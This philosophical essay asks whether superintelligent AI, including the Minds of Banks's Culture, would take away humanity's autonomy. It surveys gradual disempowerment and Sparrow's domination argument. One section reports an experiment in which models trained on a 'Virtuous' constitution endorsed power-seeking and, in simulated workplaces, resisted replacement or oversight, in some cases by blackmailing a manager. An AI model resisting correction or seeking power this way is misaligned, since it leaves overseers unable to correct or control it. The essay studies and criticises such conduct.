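About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, according to Banks's *A few notes on The Culture*. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain at will, and never have to work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and many of the habitats. The people aboard a starship do nothing to run it, and Banks ranks them "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

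In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, argued that the Minds spoil the Culture even though they mean well. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he had gathered an army before they arrived and could have won without them. Similarly, a Mind in the Culture could do any good work better and faster than a person could, so people have become minor characters in their own history.

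Yudkowsky hoped that people would gradually grow into greater minds themselves and then decide what sort of galaxy to make. Until then, he thought, any superintelligence they built should have no feelings, if possible, so that it would not be a new person who took over the leading role. One reader replied that among billions of people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else, as a Mind does. A machine without feelings could also make every important decision, so Yudkowsky's precaution protects humanity only if the machine leaves the large choices to people.

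Yudkowsky complains of both feeling useless and having no say, but either can occur without the other. A rich heir may control every detail of his life and still feel useless, while a conscript building a flood barrier is badly needed but decides nothing. Banks took the feeling of uselessness seriously. In the Culture, a small section called Contact helps less fortunate civilisations, which lets everyone else feel useful at second hand.

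People in the Culture also have more say than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Anyone may call a vote on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Before the Culture's great war, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority who voted against it stayed neutral. Many real democracies give their citizens less say. But the machine that carries out a habitat's decisions usually runs its library and communications too, so voters depend on it for information as well as for carrying out what they decide. Banks writes that even the most arrogant starships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

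Another reader told Yudkowsky that people need the Minds because without them somebody would always try to seize power. This argument resembles Bostrom's case for a world authority and has the same drawback, since nobody could stop Minds powerful enough to stop any human tyrant.

### What humanity has to lose

Sandberg distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that AI might take from humanity. If people lost practical autonomy, they would be so powerless that their survival or well-being was in danger, for example because machines with other aims controlled the food supply. Moral autonomy is harder to define, because what people would lose with it depends on one's ethical theory. An Aristotelian, for instance, might say that they would lose the chance to exercise practical wisdom in the most important matters. The people of the Culture are healthy and comfortable for as long as the Minds wish them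 to be, so the autonomy they have already lost is mainly moral.

Sandberg adds that even someone who thinks all moral claims are false has a reason to value autonomy, because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. But this is a weak reason to keep real control, since a clever machine could give people the same feeling by holding votes only on questions where every answer was harmless. They would be just as happy without controlling anything important.

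Autonomy requires both rational reflection and the power to act on it. Sandberg argues that humanity reflects to some extent but can seldom act on its conclusions, because states remain free to act independently. The exceptions he gives include the ozone treaty, the International Court of Justice and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He concludes that humanity has little autonomy now, though far more than it had a few centuries ago, and that it may slowly be gaining more.

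If he is right, people who handed the world to machines would mostly be giving up a future chance to govern themselves, since humanity has hardly done so yet. That could still be a great loss, just as a colony that never becomes independent misses something important even though it has never governed itself.

### How influence could drain away

Humanity could lose control of its future without any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so rulers who neglect their people too badly tend to fall. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. AI could remove it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect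 that deliberate control would then become harder too.

| | What has tied it to people | What AI could change | Milder outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages | AI does the work and makes more of the investments | People get richer but control a shrinking share | People cannot afford land, energy or food |
| Culture | Ideas need human hosts, and those that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI systems create ideas, select them and pass them on | Human art flourishes at the margins | Ideologies spread however much they harm people |
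| State | Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers | AI supplies the revenue, the administration and the force | Elections continue but decide little | Governments treat people as a nuisance |

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcomes relative disempowerment and the worse ones absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 70 of them, which is about the share that consumer spending makes up in the United States. A century later it produces 10,000 units and people consume 210. They are three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 70% to about 2%. Machines might use most of the rest to build computers for purposes that nobody understands.

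Competition makes it hard to resist handing decisions to machines. If one firm has a manager review every decision and its rival lets a machine decide in seconds, the careful firm may lose its customers. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use machines.

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm. It has spread partly because machines can copy it easily, whereas older stories lasted only if people wanted to retell them.

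States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they have less need to listen to the public. The same could happen to governments in an economy run by machines. AI could reduce that need further by replacing the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check, because fixing one may put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody goes hungry, but every household then depends on a state that no longer depends on them.

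### Does the argument hold, and is it happening?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is reasonable for now, since progress shows no sign of stopping.

The political step seems weaker. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers and officials, and that today's workers support pensions because they expect to retire themselves. No state has yet been able to do without human help, so neither example is conclusive. But both suggest that strong institutions can protect people long after their labour stops mattering, if those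 institutions are in place beforehand.

Risk analysts can include much of this in their models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual disempowerment as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. An analyst could estimate the probability of each link. But this chain ends in poverty, so a comfortable future in which people decide nothing would count as a success unless the analyst added a separate outcome for it.

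The evidence so far is mixed. People already let AI agents write software, answer email and buy things for them, but workers' share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite. This suggests that the economy still depends on people about as much as it used to. But in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise at first while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything, so good wages today would be poor evidence about how the process will end.

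Knowing who decides would be more useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. A traveller who tells an agent to find the cheapest flight to Rome has delegated only a chore. She delegates a decision if she lets it choose the destination, though it is a small one that she can easily reverse.

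The longer machines make decisions for people, the harder it may become for people to take those decisions back. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people in a world with artificial general intelligence may lose the skills of critical thinking, decision-making and even social care. If a city council followed a machine's advice for forty years, its members might still have the legal right to refuse it but no longer know when they should.

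### Law and markets as aids to thought

People already have help in governing themselves. No single sailor can navigate a large warship, for example, so the crew do it together, using charts, instruments and a division of labour. In a sense, the thinking is spread across the crew and their equipment. Sandberg, C. Holm and L. Fisher apply this idea to society in *Law, Liberty, Leviathan*, a book that Sandberg in March 2025 listed as forthcoming.

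Sandberg's talk *Law, Liberty and Leviathan* outlines the argument that AI might make humanity *more* autonomous by giving it the coordination it lacks. Institutions, from queues to markets, already help people with limited minds to coordinate. If these institutions extend human thinking, then software can extend it too. Sandberg calls this the continuity thesis. He thinks humanity may never be able to govern itself without such help, though nobody has shown this.

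Suppose two hundred countries want a treaty on engineered viruses. An AI system could read every country's objections, explain each country's fears to the others and suggest wording they might all accept. If the delegates then understood the text and chose to sign it, humanity would have acted on its own reasons more effectively than it could before. If the system instead wrote a treaty that nobody could understand, and the delegates signed because its treaties had always worked, the result might be just as good, but humanity would have decided little. Sandberg accepts that the hopeful version works only if AI is part of authentic human reflection.

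His own argument also has the less welcome consequence that people might rationally hand their autonomy to a computer that could run the economy better than a free market. Sandberg's *Serf's up* calls this "the serfdom conclusion". One traditional defence of liberty is that letting millions of people make their own choices in free markets makes everyone richer. *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a related Stockholm University research project that Sandberg manages, asks whether we should discard liberty and equality before the law if a computer could do better, a conclusion it calls "seemingly unattractive".

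This conclusion follows only if liberty matters solely for what it produces. People who defend free speech only because it exposes errors will have no argument against letting a machine that makes no errors decide. The continuity thesis is therefore compatible with either future. Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same observation, that institutions work through human participation, and fear what will happen when people stop participating.

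### Would a virtuous machine leave the decisions to us?

If AI systems are to take part in humanity's deliberations, it seems natural to give them good characters. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested what this might do by training language models on three constitutions, or written sets of principles. The Virtuous constitution, based on modern versions of Aristotle's ethics, encourages honesty, justice, the pursuit of excellence, independence and a sense of one's own dignity. The Subordinate constitution adapts Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, so humans set the goals and the model accepts its place. The Generic constitution describes a helpful and harmless assistant.

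Del Pinal and colleagues produced the training examples by first getting answers from a model that helped with any request, including one for advice on stealing a grandfather's wallet. Another model criticised each answer and rewrote it according to one of the constitutions, and the model in training then learned from the rewritten answer. The researchers used three base models, the smallest being Mistral-7B.

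The main questionnaire had 779 items in 13 categories. It tested, for example, whether a model would answer that the best way to reach its goals was to get as much power as possible. Before any safety training, Mistral-7B gave the risky answer 64.7% of the time. It also gave unsafe responses to 96% of the requests in a standard test of ordinary misuse, covering areas such as weapons, harassment and misinformation.

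At every level of training, the Virtuous models endorsed significantly more of the risky statements than the others, and the Subordinate models endorsed the fewest. The Virtuous models were about as safe as the Generic ones against ordinary misuse, while the Subordinate models were the least safe. Del Pinal and colleagues also further trained a Generic model that was already fairly safe. More Virtuous training made it endorse more of the risky statements, and more Subordinate training made it endorse fewer but also made it easier to misuse.

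A model that says it wants power may never try to get it. To test how models act, Del Pinal and colleagues put them in simulated workplaces, using larger base models that could handle the tasks. In 50 set-ups, another AI played a colleague with apparent authority and pressed the model to give something up, such as control of a process. In 240 others, the model learned from staff emails that its employer planned, for example, to replace it or make it seek approval before acting. In both tests, the Virtuous models resisted more than the Subordinate ones, which was consistent with the direction of their answers.

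The email test defined resistance broadly. A model that asked its employer to reconsider scored the same as one that blackmailed a manager, though a good employee might well ask and then accept the decision. The Virtuous constitution also praised independence, so it is not very surprising that models trained on it resisted. A different account of virtue might put more weight on humility and teach a powerful new AI to accept correction from people who cannot yet check its judgement. The experiment does not rule this out, and Del Pinal and colleagues want to test other constitutions. Results from a simulated office also may not carry over to a superintelligence running a planet.

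Vasili Arkhipov refused to consent when his captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a machine trained to accept authority might have agreed. A completely obedient AI would also greatly help a dictator, because it would never refuse to fire on a crowd. Del Pinal and colleagues themselves note that the misuse of obedient systems could threaten humanity's existence.

The tests for "existential risk" measured dispositions that would make a very capable AI harder to control, but not whether it would want to hurt anyone. Virtuous machines might let people flourish, perhaps within limits suited to human abilities, but whether people did so "would not be entirely up to us". People in the Culture are in roughly this position.

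### Does it matter who decides if everyone is well?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks a superintelligence's kindness would not make such a life acceptable. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one agent dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. A dog with a gentle owner may roam the house freely, but only while the owner permits it. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, and Sparrow thinks nobody could face a superintelligence that way.

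Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence even if it only carried out what they had decided. On his view, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if its designers could somehow guarantee that it would never want to harm us, it would still be able to. He concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

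His standard is very demanding. The leaders of the nuclear powers can already kill most people in other countries, who can neither vote them out nor stop them with an army. Nearly everyone is therefore already unfree by this standard, so the important question is whether machines would make things better or worse. A kind machine that freed a prisoner from a dictator's camp, where she had no say in anything, would give her far more control over her own life. Critics who warn that humanity would lose control sometimes forget how few people have much now. Still, the prisoner's lack of a say is an injustice we should correct, and it gives us no reason to take away everyone else's say. A machine could also rule indefinitely, whereas a dictator eventually dies.

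As a cleaner test, Yudkowsky suggests imagining the Culture with the same health, wealth and freedom but without any Minds above us, and asking which version we would prefer. Most people would probably prefer the version without Minds. A utilitarian could say that these people expect to be happier that way. But people in the Culture can release mood-altering drugs into their own blood at will, so we can suppose that both populations are equally content. Anyone who still prefers the version without Minds must think that something besides contentment matters.

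This doesn't tell us how much it matters. Suppose that human rule carries a 10% chance of extinction and machine rule only 2%, but that machine rule would certainly end self-government for ever. Let *c* be the fraction of the future's value that this would destroy. The expected losses are then

human rule: 0.10

machine rule: 0.02 + 0.98*c*

Machine rule is better only if *c*, the share of the future's value that depends on self-government, is below about 0.08, so someone who puts that share at even a tenth should keep control. Even a modest value for autonomy can outweigh a large gain in safety here because the loss of autonomy is almost certain, whereas in the surveillance example the analyst multiplied the harm of despotism by a small probability. If human rule carried a 50% chance of extinction, though, the threshold would rise to about 0.49, and many people who care about autonomy would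 reasonably give it up.

### Choosing to let go

If people handed power to machines after long discussion and an honest vote, it would be odd to say that they had lost their autonomy by using it, but they could still lose it later. A woman who hates dealing with money and hires an accountant is still running her own life, because she chose him, can question his advice and can dismiss him. But if he gradually acquires all her passwords and she forgets how to read a bank statement, she comes to depend on his goodwill. She no longer has a real choice about whether to keep him, even though she hired him freely.

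Humanity could delegate a great deal to machines and remain autonomous, as long as people could still roughly understand what the machines were doing, refuse it and take the work back. The citizens in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels can vote, but they probably could not run a habitat without the Mind that manages it. A permanent transfer of decisions to machines would also bind people not yet born, who could not consent to it through a vote held in 2100.

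Choices that each person makes freely may still leave humanity as a whole with less control. Each patient may sensibly prefer a machine that diagnoses illness better than any doctor. If all of them do, medical schools close, and within two generations nobody can tell whether the machines are making mistakes, although nobody chose that result. A government might prevent this by paying hospitals to keep training human doctors, which would protect collective autonomy at a modest cost to taxpayers.

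If a government banned the machines instead, patients would die for the sake of humanity's independence. If one of them wanted the treatment and the majority refused it, the majority would increase humanity's control over its future by taking away her control over her own life. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis thought that societies create their own norms and institutions. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* reports that an interviewer asked him in 1990 whether this view undermined individual autonomy. It need not, since people can make most of their choices only within some shared language and law. But collective autonomy is valuable largely because of what it lets people do with their lives, so it is a poor reason for letting somebody die.

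Pilots leave most of a long flight to the autopilot, but they practise flying by hand so that they can take over. A city could likewise have its officials run the water supply or draw up the budget without AI for a few weeks each year. The officials would work more slowly and make more mistakes, and residents would have to decide how much inconvenience to accept to preserve these skills.
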